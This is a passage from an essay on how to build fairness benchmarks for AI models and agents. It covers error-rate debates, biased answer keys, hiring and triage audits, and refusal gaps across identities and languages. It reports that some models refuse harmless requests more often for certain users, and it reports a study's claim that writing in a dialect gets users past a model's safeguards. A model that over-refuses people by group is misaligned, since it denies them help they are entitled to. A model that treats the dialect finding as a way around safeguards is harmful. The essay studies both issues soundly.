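Now suppose the bank's monitoring becomes less selective in group A and sends the agent another 1,500 accounts, all obviously sound, which the agent leaves open. The agent has still frozen the same 100 sound accounts in group A, but now out of 2,000, so the group's false positive rate falls to 0.05 and the gap disappears. No honest customer has regained access to an account, and the bank has placed 1,500 more honest people under suspicion. A developer who could choose the test cases could pass a benchmark the same way, by adding easy cases.

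In *Fairness in machine learning*, Robert Long (2020) argues that equal false positive rates don't measure fairness. He compares risk scores to grades in two sections of a course. A teacher who marks both sections by the same standard may still make more mistakes in one, for instance because more of its students are near a borderline. A student in that section has no reason to prefer the other, because the same work would get the same grade there. Long thinks calibration is the better measure.

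Moving the cutoffs to equalise the rates can also be hard to defend, because the bank might have to freeze an account in group B while leaving an account in group A open that is more likely to be stolen.

The comparison with grades works only if the teacher marks the right things. If the bank's agent relies on foreign logins, an honest frequent flyer in either group may score 0.80, though travel records might have lowered the score. A person's score depends on what the developer chose to measure, and that choice can be worse for one group than for another.

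### What to believe and what to do

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman gives error rates a larger role. She argues that calibration and precision help people decide how strongly to believe a prediction, while fairness usually concerns how they act on it. The right action also depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be.

In one of her examples, a mother finds a live bat in her house, where her baby has been sleeping. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because rabies is fatal without early treatment. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues for damages. Her belief is the same in both trials, but wrongly convicting John is a much worse mistake than wrongly finding him liable.

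Hellman suggests using the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as a sign of how heavily a system weighs each kind of mistake. If juries could convict white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, that would clearly be racial discrimination. She thinks different error ratios can amount to the same kind of discrimination. ProPublica's figures for COMPAS give a ratio of about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

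She concedes that the ratio can mislead, because it also depends on who enters the system. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the courts' error ratio would change even if the courts kept the same standard of proof. The bank's agent applies the same cutoff to both groups, but its ratio is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The 1,500 extra accounts would lower group A's ratio to 0.25 as well.

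Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as grounds for suspicion, a reason for a developer to check whether the data are biased and whether the system worsens an earlier injustice. She is less troubled by a system that is merely less accurate for one group. If an exam measures women's knowledge better than men's, it matters whether the mistakes raise the men's grades or lower them.

A benchmark can also test the standard of proof directly. Testers could start with an account that looks legitimate, add signs of theft one at a time, and record how many it takes for the agent to freeze the account, repeating the test with names from each group. If the agent consistently needs two warning signs for a group A name and three for a group B name, it is applying a lower standard of proof to group A. The result would not depend on how risk is spread among the bank's real customers.

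### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's example leaves out a morally important feature of most predictions about people. Anyone can measure a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but a court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to see how often they commit a crime, so it has to rely on records of other people who resemble the defendant.

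Some argue that predicting what a person will do from other people's records may violate that person's right to be treated as an individual, although other considerations can outweigh that right. Such predictions may therefore need to meet extra conditions, such as equal error rates, even if predictions about coins don't. Because nearly all machine learning relies on other people's records, this would limit the relevance of Hedden's claim about predictions in general, though it would not refute it.

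Hedden gives a partial answer by repeating the example with any calibrated predictor of ordinary behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and assigning people to rooms at random. Error rates can again differ between the rooms, but the predictor still doesn't seem unfair to anyone because of their room. This version is harder to dismiss because the predictor could have learned from other people's records. It is a less persuasive guide to groups that have suffered discrimination, because past mistreatment can affect both the records and what people chose to record.

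Other philosophers make that history part of the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. By that standard, the bank's gap might be acceptable today but become unfair once somebody builds a better agent. Babic and Johnson King ask whether the people behind a system care equally about each group, and treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that they don't.

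### Is calibration enough?

Calibrated scores can still treat groups unfairly. Suppose the bank scored every suspicious account at its group's base rate, 0.50 for group A and 0.20 for group B, without examining any of them. The scores would be calibrated within each group, but with a cutoff of 0.3, the bank would freeze every one of these accounts in group A and none in group B.

Hedden discusses a similar case, in which the coins have no labels but everyone knows that coins in one room land heads 10% of the time and coins in the other room 30% of the time. The only way to produce calibrated scores is to base them on which room a coin is in. If he had to choose, Hedden would give up the rule against using group membership rather than calibration. US employers would have trouble doing the same, because they are not allowed to adjust test scores by race or sex.

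Calibration also depends on which groups a tester compares. Hu objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a score can be calibrated for men and women, and for Black and white people, but not for every other group those people belong to. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for all of them. Hu therefore rejects the claim that calibration makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring, where people don't regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias. It leaves open the possibility of adjusting a system's results to reduce a gap in false positives.

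Eva proposes a weaker requirement, base rate tracking, under which differences between groups' average scores must match the differences between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that even this requirement is incompatible with equal error rates except in trivial cases.

For many systems, calibration is also an easy test to pass. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training, without any fairness constraint, produces calibration in many settings. They also proved that a learned score violates equal error rates more strongly as it gets closer to the best possible score. A benchmark that tested only calibration would therefore fail few models trained to predict the outcome. It might reveal more about an agent built on a general-purpose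 language model, which may never have been trained on data on thefts at the bank.

### When the correct answer depends on the group

The correct answer sometimes depends on a person's group, although the argument over error rates assumes it does not. For example, US law on compulsory military service applies only to men, so a model that describes the same duty for women is wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise such differences in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025).

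Most bias benchmarks change the group mentioned in a question and check whether the answer changes. A program could pass by deleting every name, pronoun and mention of religion before giving the question to the model. Its answers would be the same for every group, even if they were all wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring which group a question mentions.

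They also separate questions by the kind of answer they require. Descriptive questions are about facts, and normative questions are about what people should do or value. A third kind, which they call correlation tests, includes prompts such as completing "The woman worked as". These prompts don't specify whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be, so a difference between groups is hard to interpret. More than half of the benchmarks they reviewed were of this kind.

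Their own test consists of eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each, or 16,000 in total.

| Benchmark | Kind | What a question might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries had a higher share of Christians in 2010? |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which racial group was overrepresented in a particular job? |
| Law | Descriptive | May a synagogue consider religion when it hires a director? |
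| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group could more reasonably claim persecution in a given country? |
| Harmful assumptions | Normative | Is it worse to assume that a man in a wheelchair didn't understand a discussion, or a man with a briefcase? |
| Harmful phrases | Normative | Which of two insulting remarks about different groups is more harmful? |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Should there be more effort to recruit a particular group into a job? |
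| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party? |

In each benchmark, 1,000 questions call for distinguishing between the groups and another 1,000 call for treating them alike. The difference awareness score is the share of the first set that a model answers correctly. A second score, contextual awareness, measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between them in 600 questions from the first set and wrongly does so in 200 from the second. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 800, or 0.75. Random guessing would score about one-third on both.

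Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on the older bias benchmarks BBQ and DiscrimEval but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. AI companies have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a model can score almost perfectly on the older benchmarks and much worse on the new ones.

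Common attempts to reduce bias made it worse. The researchers added four debiasing prompts to three of the larger models, including one that told the model it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and most sharply on the normative questions. When told to be fair, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered instead that neither sex was. The exception was the asylum benchmark, perhaps because the prompts made models more likely to grant one group asylum than to refuse both. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't have.

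A false answer to a descriptive question is a mistake whatever one's politics, but the normative benchmarks are easier to dispute. Someone who opposes affirmative action will think a model is right to recommend no extra recruitment for any group. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose benchmarks that suit their purpose and values, and generally advise against averaging the results.

One decision at the bank can raise both kinds of question. A new surname on an identity document is weaker evidence of theft for women, because they more often change their names when they marry. An agent that knows this may lock out fewer women. Whether it should treat a man with a new surname more suspiciously than a woman with one is a question of values. A matched set that changed "Mrs" to "Mr" and required the same decision would reflect the view that it should not. That view is reasonable, but the benchmark's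 documentation should state it.

### When the answer key is biased

An error rate is only as reliable as the answer key, the record of what the correct decision would have been. The key for COMPAS recorded arrests, which, as Long points out, are not the same as reoffending. If police watch one group more closely, a score can overstate that group's crime risk even if it predicts arrests equally well for both groups.

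Hellman traces the same worry to a 1976 Supreme Court case, *Craig v. Boren*. Oklahoma allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the law with statistics showing that police arrested more young men for drunk driving. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because police might be arresting reckless young men while escorting reckless young women home.

A biased answer key can make a system appear to treat the people it harms more fairly than it does. Suppose the bank's investigators, who decide afterwards which accounts were stolen, wrongly label as stolen 50 of the 100 honest customers' accounts that the agent froze in group A. Of the 500 frozen accounts, the key now lists 450 as stolen and 50 as not stolen. The measured false positive rate falls from 100 ÷ 500, or 0.20, to 50 ÷ 450, or 0.11, and precision appears to rise from 0.80 to 0.90. A perfect agent would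 leave those 50 mislabeled accounts open, and the benchmark would count each of them as a missed theft.

When a benchmark's answer key consists of past decisions, a system can get a perfect score by copying them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, all equally qualified, and the employer hires 60 of the men and 40 of the women. If the benchmark treats those decisions as a measure of merit, a model that reproduces them makes no errors for either sex. A model that selects 50 of each has at least ten false negatives among the men and ten false positives among the women, so it looks biased against men.

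Calibration doesn't protect against errors in the answer key, because a tester checks it against the same key. The remedy is better evidence of the outcome. Hellman cites a proposal by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson to count only arrests for serious violent crimes, which probably depend less on where police patrol. The bank could have a second team investigate a random sample of accounts without knowing the customers' groups or the agent's decisions. With invented cases, the designer decides which accounts are stolen, so the key can't contain an investigator's mistake. It can still contain the designer's assumptions, for example if every invented thief logs in from abroad.

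Hellman's other concern, which she calls compounding injustice, would remain even with better evidence. Suppose that prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board could use that fact accurately, but it would be keeping people in prison partly because somebody had wronged them. At the bank, thefts may be more common in group A because another company leaked its customers' passwords. The base rate would be accurate, but when the agent locked out honest customers, the leak would harm them a second time. Hellman thinks this is a reason to hesitate before using the data, though not always a decisive one.

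### Failures, warnings and neither

These arguments support failing a system for some differences, investigating others and accepting the rest.

| Finding | How a benchmark can treat it |
|---|---|
| The agent repeatedly makes different decisions on copies of a case when group membership should not matter | Failure |
| The agent needs less evidence to act against one group than another | Failure |
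| A risk score overstates one group's risk, according to a reliable key | Failure |
| The model denies a factual difference between groups, or invents one | Failure |
| False positive or false negative rates differ on realistic cases | Warning |
| The system meets every criterion, but the key may be biased | Warning |
| The agent intervenes more often in one group, in line with a reliably measured difference in base rates | Neither |
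| The model correctly distinguishes between groups | Neither |
| The model's answer conflicts with a contested value that the benchmark has not stated | Neither |

The entry on risk scores is the most open to dispute, since some philosophers deny that fairness requires calibration. Requiring calibration is easiest to defend when people rely directly on the score. A bank employee who sees that an account is "80% likely to be stolen" will act on that figure. If the true risk for group A's accounts with that score is 60%, the employee will be too quick to freeze them.

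Both sides of the main dispute should be able to accept unequal error rates as a warning, because Hedden allows that they can be evidence of unfairness and Hellman regards them as a reason to investigate. The investigation would check whether the agent applies the same standard of proof to each group, whether the answer key is reliable, and whether better information would separate honest customers from thieves. If the agent uses a lower standard for group A, the disparity counts as a failure. If the gap comes only from how risk is spread, these arguments don't show that the agent is unfair, although Lazar and Stone would still object if the bank could reasonably do better for a disadvantaged group.

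A gap that isn't the agent's fault can still do a lot of harm, and the best remedy may be to change something other than the agent. Hedden compares this to a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour, which is hardest on the poor. The city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Likewise, the bank could keep its agent and let customers prove their identity within minutes of a freeze, which would most help the group with the most wrongful lockouts.

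## Which mistakes do models and agents make, and on whom do they fall?

The bank's table counts two mistakes, freezing a legitimate account and leaving a stolen one open, but its agent can make others. It might ask an honest customer for a passport and a video call, or pass a clear case to a human team that takes three days to reply. These customers keep their accounts, so the false positive rate doesn't change, but one group may face much more trouble than another.

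| Mistake | Example at the bank | Who bears the cost | Tests that can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting when it shouldn't | Freezing a sound account, or helping a thief reset the owner's password | The account holder, who in the second case is a third party to the conversation | Cases with known answers; sets of harmful requests |
| Refusing or failing to act when it should | Refusing to explain how card fraud works, or leaving a stolen account open | The user who asked, or the account holder | Harmless requests that look risky; cases with known answers |
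| Demanding extra proof or escalating without need | Asking for a second identity document, or sending a clear case to a human reviewer | The customer who waits, and the staff who do the review | Few; AgentFairBench counts requests for more information |
| Failing to escalate | Deciding an ambiguous case alone | The customer, or the thief's next victim | Cases that an expert has already rated for urgency |
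| Doing the task worse | Giving vaguer advice to customers who write in Vietnamese | The user | Side-by-side comparisons of answers |

Safety tests mostly cover the first two rows, which are unsafe compliance (carrying out a request the model should have refused) and false refusal (refusing a harmless one).

A model's mistake can harm the user or the people a request targets, so the group that matters may be either one's. If a model writes an insulting essay about Canadians, it harms Canadians whoever asked for it. A test has to vary the user's identity to detect a model that refuses some users more often, and vary the target to detect one that protects some targets better than others.

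### Who gets refused?

Content moderation had a similar problem before chatbots did. In 2019, researchers found that toxicity classifiers, which scan posts for abuse, flagged African American English more often than other English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites later evidence that grammar and word choice can change such a classifier's decision regardless of what the writer meant.

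They then tested whether language models refuse people because of their stated identity or their dialect. They gave two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In half of the conditions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other half, he gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

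Qwen never refused. Gemma refused a user who said he was Black 7.5 percentage points more often than one who said he was white, and refused one who said he was Singaporean 1.8 points less often. Most of its refusals evaded the task without citing a policy. It did this 630 times (28% of prompts) for the user who said he was Black, 116 times (5%) for the user of African American English, 95 times (4%) for the user of standard English who gave no biography, and 16 times (under 1%) for the user of Singaporean English.

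Haq and Saldías conclude that using dialect gets users past the model's safeguards. Their counts support this for Singaporean English but not for African American English, whose users received slightly more evasions than users of standard English who gave no biography. Most of the drop in evasions seems to come from leaving out the biography.

Dialect also affected tone. Gemma and Qwen's answers were slightly gentler when a user said he was Black or Singaporean, and slightly more negative when he wrote in either dialect. Stating a Black identity therefore led to more refusals but gentler wording, while writing in the dialect led to fewer refusals but harsher wording. Gentler wording isn't obviously better. When asked about a former congressman, the models mentioned "legal trouble" to users who stated a Black or Singaporean identity, but told dialect users that he had gone to prison, which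 is more informative. The dialect appeared in only one instruction, which the researchers had drafted with an AI's help, so the results may not hold for people who actually speak it.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) assigned the identity to the model instead of the user. They instructed 16 open models to take on one of 15 personas, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and then gave them harmless classification tasks. On average, the models refused 14.7% of the time when rating how offensive a text was, but only 1.4% of the time when judging whether one sentence followed from another.

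Across the offensiveness task and a similar one about politeness, refusal rates averaged 14.7% for the Black persona, 12.3% for the white one, about 8% for the Muslim and transgender ones, and between 4% and 5% for a man or a woman. Since the white persona came second, the models may have been reacting to any mention of race. A few older models also raised the averages considerably. In the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B 0.1%, although Gemma got worse between generations. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas.

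Language can matter more than any of these identities. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured how often three open models refused harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones.

| Harmless requests refused | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 14.3% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 7.5% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Basque | 22.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% |
| Chinese | 8.6% | 10.2% | 5.9% |
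| Czech | 7.0% | 47.9% | 11.3% |

The language with the highest refusal rate varies by model. Of these five groups, Amharic speakers have the highest refusal rate with Llama and the lowest with Olmo. Olmo's low rate in Amharic may not be a sign of better performance, because a model that can barely process a request can also fail to detect that it looks dangerous.

Large gaps between languages can be avoided. After additional multilingual safety training, Llama refused 4.9% of the harmless requests in Basque and none in Amharic or Czech. But a model can also lower its false refusals by refusing fewer requests of every kind, so a benchmark has to check whether it still refuses harmful requests in the same languages.

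### Who gets less protection?

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored the safety of 14 models from 0 to 1 on harmful requests in English and in a full sample covering four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. The other twelve scored 0.03 lower on average in the full sample than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models rose by 0.03.

These figures understate the gaps because the overall scores include English prompts, which make up a quarter of the four-language sample. If Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, it must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages, which makes the gap about 0.16 rather than 0.12.

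Many multilingual tests are just translated English prompts, which can miss dangers specific to one country, such as a local ethnic conflict. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a test for ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Wolof. They generated about 500 scenarios per language, set in a particular country. For each scenario they wrote two harmless and two harmful requests that differed only in the user's intention. Native speakers then checked and labelled the requests.

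The researchers tested general models and guardrail models, which are filters that sort requests into safe and unsafe. In the African languages, nearly half of the guardrail models scored 53% or lower on F1, which combines precision with the share of cases caught. The general models did better. Models that were better at recognising harmful requests often had larger gaps between English and the African languages, so a developer who chose a filter by its English score might also get a large gap.

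Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also depend on which group the request targets. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 groups into 800 requests for demeaning text. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers have all since replaced. On average, the models refused most often when the target was transgender people, Mexicans, Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was men, women, Americans, Canadians, the French or Taoists. GPT-4o, however, showed no statistically significant difference by gender.

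The least protected groups were therefore mostly those that face less abuse. The model should have refused all of these requests, so a developer could close the gap by protecting Canadians better without protecting anyone less. That option is open even to a developer who might tolerate the gap because they think abuse does more harm to a vulnerable group.

### How an average hides opposite gaps

Suppose the bank adds an assistant that answers customers in two languages, and tests it on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests in each.

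| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Harmful requests carried out | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct responses | 175 of 200 (87.5%) | 175 of 200 (87.5%) |

A combined score would show no disparity, even though customers who use the first language often can't get help and thieves who use the second succeed four times as often as thieves who use the first. A test with only harmful requests would show that the second language is less safe but miss the false refusals in the first.

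Real models don't always trade one error for the other. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared English with Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai in four open models. They paired each model with a copy that had lost its safety behaviour and measured how much less often the normal model gave unsafe answers. On harmless questions, they measured how often a judge, GPT-5-mini, preferred the copy's answer, which they call the safety cost. Comparing each model with its own copy helps to separate the effect of safety training from the model's general weakness in a language.

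In most of the comparisons, users of the other languages got less protection than English speakers and lost more help on harmless questions. Chinese speakers got nearly as much protection as English speakers but lost more help in most of the models. With Qwen3, users of some languages lost little help, but mainly because its safeguards often failed to respond in those languages. If a designer had measured only the loss of help, Qwen3 would have looked like the fairest of the four models.

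Besides refusing or complying, a model can try to answer and fail, which can distort both error rates. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages because their replies were too poor to be useful, not because they had refused. A benchmark that counts every unhelpful reply as safe would give a model a better safety score for failing to understand Wolof. Designers can avoid this by counting failed attempts separately from refusals and publishing both error rates for each language.

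### Hiring results depend on the setting

When a model makes decisions about people other than its user, as in hiring, the user may never notice a disparity. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with names suggesting a Black or white man or woman and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In this simple setting, four open models recommended interviews for Black and white candidates at rates that differed by 2 percentage points or less.

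The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. One model's gap rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

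Wherever these gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was causing the gaps, but deleting it made little difference. Models also favoured members of alumni groups from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over members of those from Georgetown or Emory. Removing names from a résumé therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

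The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. When the researchers adjusted the signals for race and gender inside the open models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points. This suggests that the models were responding to race and gender, not just to unfamiliar names.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found a larger and more consistent disadvantage for older applicants. The researchers asked ten open models to choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. One applicant appeared in eight versions, with a name that suggested a Black or white man or woman and a graduation date that suggested an age under 35 or over 45. The models tended to prefer Black, female and younger applicants. The penalty for older applicants ranged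 from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

In eight of the ten models, the age penalty grew during post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Part of the penalty may come from the test's design. Because the test changes only the graduation date, older applicants have the same work history as younger ones, which a model may treat as a sign of slow progress. A benchmark designer could check this by also testing older applicants with longer work histories.

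### Rejected by nearly every model

Several employers may use models that reject the same people. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the competitor. If each model had rejected a random half of the applicants, about 1% would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

Much of this increase came from agreement about qualifications, because post-training made the models better at matching applicants to jobs. But qualifications can't explain the differences between groups, since each applicant's qualifications were the same in every version. Models excluded older applicants 20.1% of the time and younger ones 14.5% of the time. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

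The four-fifths rule would not flag this disparity. About 80% of older applicants and 86% of younger ones were not excluded, which gives an impact ratio of 0.93, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. A test of any single model would miss the disparity too, because a modest bias in one employer's model does far more harm if every other employer's model shares it. The experiment probably overstates how often this would happen in practice, since it gave all ten models the same instructions and real employers would not.

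The hiring results show why it is unsafe to assume which group a model will disadvantage. A benchmark that looked only for harm to women or Black applicants would have passed most of the models in both studies, even though Title VII also protects men and white people. Bone and colleagues also cite some earlier audits in which models discriminated against women and others in which models favoured women.

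### Emergency triage

Women fare worse in some tests of models on medical tasks. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) examines how models decide which emergency patients need care first. Hospitals commonly rate urgency on a five-level scale, with 1 the most urgent. The researchers added invented names to records from a Boston hospital to make 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions that differed only in name and gender. They also tested a version without the name, age or gender.

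| | Pairs with different ratings | Woman less urgent ÷ man less urgent | Pairs with different ratings after removing name, age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. The disparity was widest for chest pain, where it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Gemini's overall ratio combined opposite patterns by age. It was 0.91 for patients under 45, slightly worse for men, and 2.13 for those aged 65 and over, worse for women.

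Young and Matthews set a limit of 5% for differences due to chance and conclude that all five models were sensitive to gender. The last column casts doubt on that conclusion for some models. Once name, age and gender are removed, the two descriptions in a pair should be identical, so any remaining difference is probably random. Nemotron's 43.8% is therefore evidence of inconsistency more than of gender bias. The direction of the differences is better evidence, because random changes should hurt men and women equally often. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.15 with gender in the description and exactly 1.00 after all three details were removed.

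DeepSeek would still have passed two common tests of group fairness. The share of patients it rated as urgent differed by only 2.4 percentage points between women and men. Its ratings were also well calibrated, since at each level of urgency the shares of women and men the hospital had admitted differed by at most 1.3 points. Moving a few percent of women down a level barely changes these averages, but it may make a woman with chest pain wait longer than a man with the same symptoms.

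The pairs don't show how much harm this would do. A written description leaves out much of what a nurse can see, and nobody knows the correct rating for the invented version of each patient. Gender can also be medically relevant, so some differences may be justified.

*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) used a model to study human decisions. It trained the model to imitate the triage decisions in French hospital records, then switched the patients' gender. It found a consistent difference between women and men in both French and American data. According to the paper, this shows patterns in the records, and conclusions about actual care would need further checks, such as having clinicians rate the patients again without knowing the original decision.

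### Everyday choices

People increasingly use agents for errands that no regulator oversees. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for disparities in such errands in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, using ordinary activities from the American Time Use Survey, such as ordering lunch or caring for a sick child. They had GPT-5.4 write situations with two reasonable options, then choose between them while playing characters who varied by race, gender identity or politics, with 20 different characters from each group. They found 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

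Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an app or an official form, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian characters. Only a quarter of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. Non-binary characters repeatedly chose the more private option. In almost half of the situations, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max ranked the groups in the same order in over 90% of the situations the researchers repeated.

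Both options were reasonable in each of these choices, so none of the choices is a false positive or a false negative. The mistake is closer to doing the task worse, since an agent that relies on a stereotype may not do what its user wants. The effects of small choices can also accumulate. An agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal channels might text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, which leaves the user with less evidence in a later dispute.

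The atlas can't show how common such biases are, because the researchers searched for disparities and let the model rewrite any situation that produced none, up to three times. They also told the model which group to imitate, whereas a real agent would have to infer its user's group or learn it from the user.

Alexander and colleagues showed 500 US adults pairs of cases to learn which ones people most wanted reviewed, and collected 8,010 choices. Participants prioritized decisions with higher stakes and cases where a whole group had made the same choice. The size of the gap affected their choices for politics, but not for race or gender. Different participants who saw the same pair picked the same case only 53% of the time.

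Some participants also dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed. In one situation, female characters were more likely than male ones to sound an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One person objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. Crowds can point designers to cases that experts overlook, but deciding by popular vote would leave some stereotypes uncorrected because they are familiar.

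### Mistakes that current benchmarks miss

Researchers usually find refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". In Haq and Saldías's study, Gemma failed to do the task 1,743 times, but only 38 of those failures were explicit refusals on policy grounds. In the other 98%, it responded without doing the task, for example by requesting the full prompt when it already had all the information it needed. A phrase search could therefore show equal refusal rates across groups even if an agent repeatedly requested more information from one of them. AgentFairBench is unusual in measuring such requests.

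Benchmarks also miss answers that are merely worse. On two of Yoon and colleagues' three sets of harmless questions, safety training added almost no refusals in most settings, but the judge still often preferred the copy of the model without it. When both versions answered, the preferred answer usually gave more practical steps or covered more of the question. A customer who asks in Korean how to recover a stolen account might get a polite reply that leaves out the phone number to call.

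Failing to escalate can be a bigger problem than a test of group differences suggests. The hospital had put 16.8% of the patients in the *EQUITRIAGE* descriptions at the most urgent level, but Gemini 3 Flash put 1.6% there. It rated 78% of the patients who belonged at that level one step too low. Among those patients, changing the gender led the model to rate the woman as less urgent in 75 pairs and the man as less urgent in 37. A benchmark that reported only the gap between women and men would miss that the model rated most of these patients too low. None of these studies measures the opposite mistake of sending one group's clear cases to a human reviewer more often.

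Results from testing a single model also may not hold for a system that combines several. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had two agents negotiate how to divide intensive care beds, ventilators and other resources among eight patients. One agent followed an ethical framework, such as helping the worst off first. The other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain groups over medical need. After three rounds, their joint decision could meet standards of fairness that neither agent's own proposal met. Chaki and colleagues also cite studies in which interaction between agents made bias worse.

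Testers at the bank could detect many of these mistakes by running each case in a matched set to its end and recording how many documents the agent requested, whether it called in a person, how long the customer waited and whether the final answer was correct. If honest customers in both groups kept their accounts, but those in group A had to supply three documents and those in group B only one, the false positive rates would match, but the records would still show the extra burden on group A.

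## How should one kind of error be weighed against another?

A customer who has to send the bank three documents instead of one loses an hour. A customer whom the agent locks out may miss the rent, and one whose account a thief empties may lose a year's savings. A benchmark that counts each of these as one mistake treats them as equally bad. Under cost weighting, the designer instead gives each kind of mistake a number for the harm it does, multiplies that number by how often the mistake happens in each group, and compares the groups' expected harm per person.

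### Expected harm

For the bank's two main mistakes, the formula is

expected harm per account = cost of a wrongful freeze × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate + cost of a missed theft × base rate × false negative rate

Suppose each mistake does 1 unit of harm. With the original agent, group A's expected harm is 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.20, or 200 units per 1,000 suspicious accounts. Group B's is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.08, or 80 units per 1,000.

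*No-Free-Fairness* points out that many familiar fairness measures are versions of this sum with particular weights. If missed thefts get zero weight and the designer looks only at sound accounts, the sum becomes the false positive rate. A designer whose benchmark compares only false positive rates has therefore already chosen to give missed thefts no weight.

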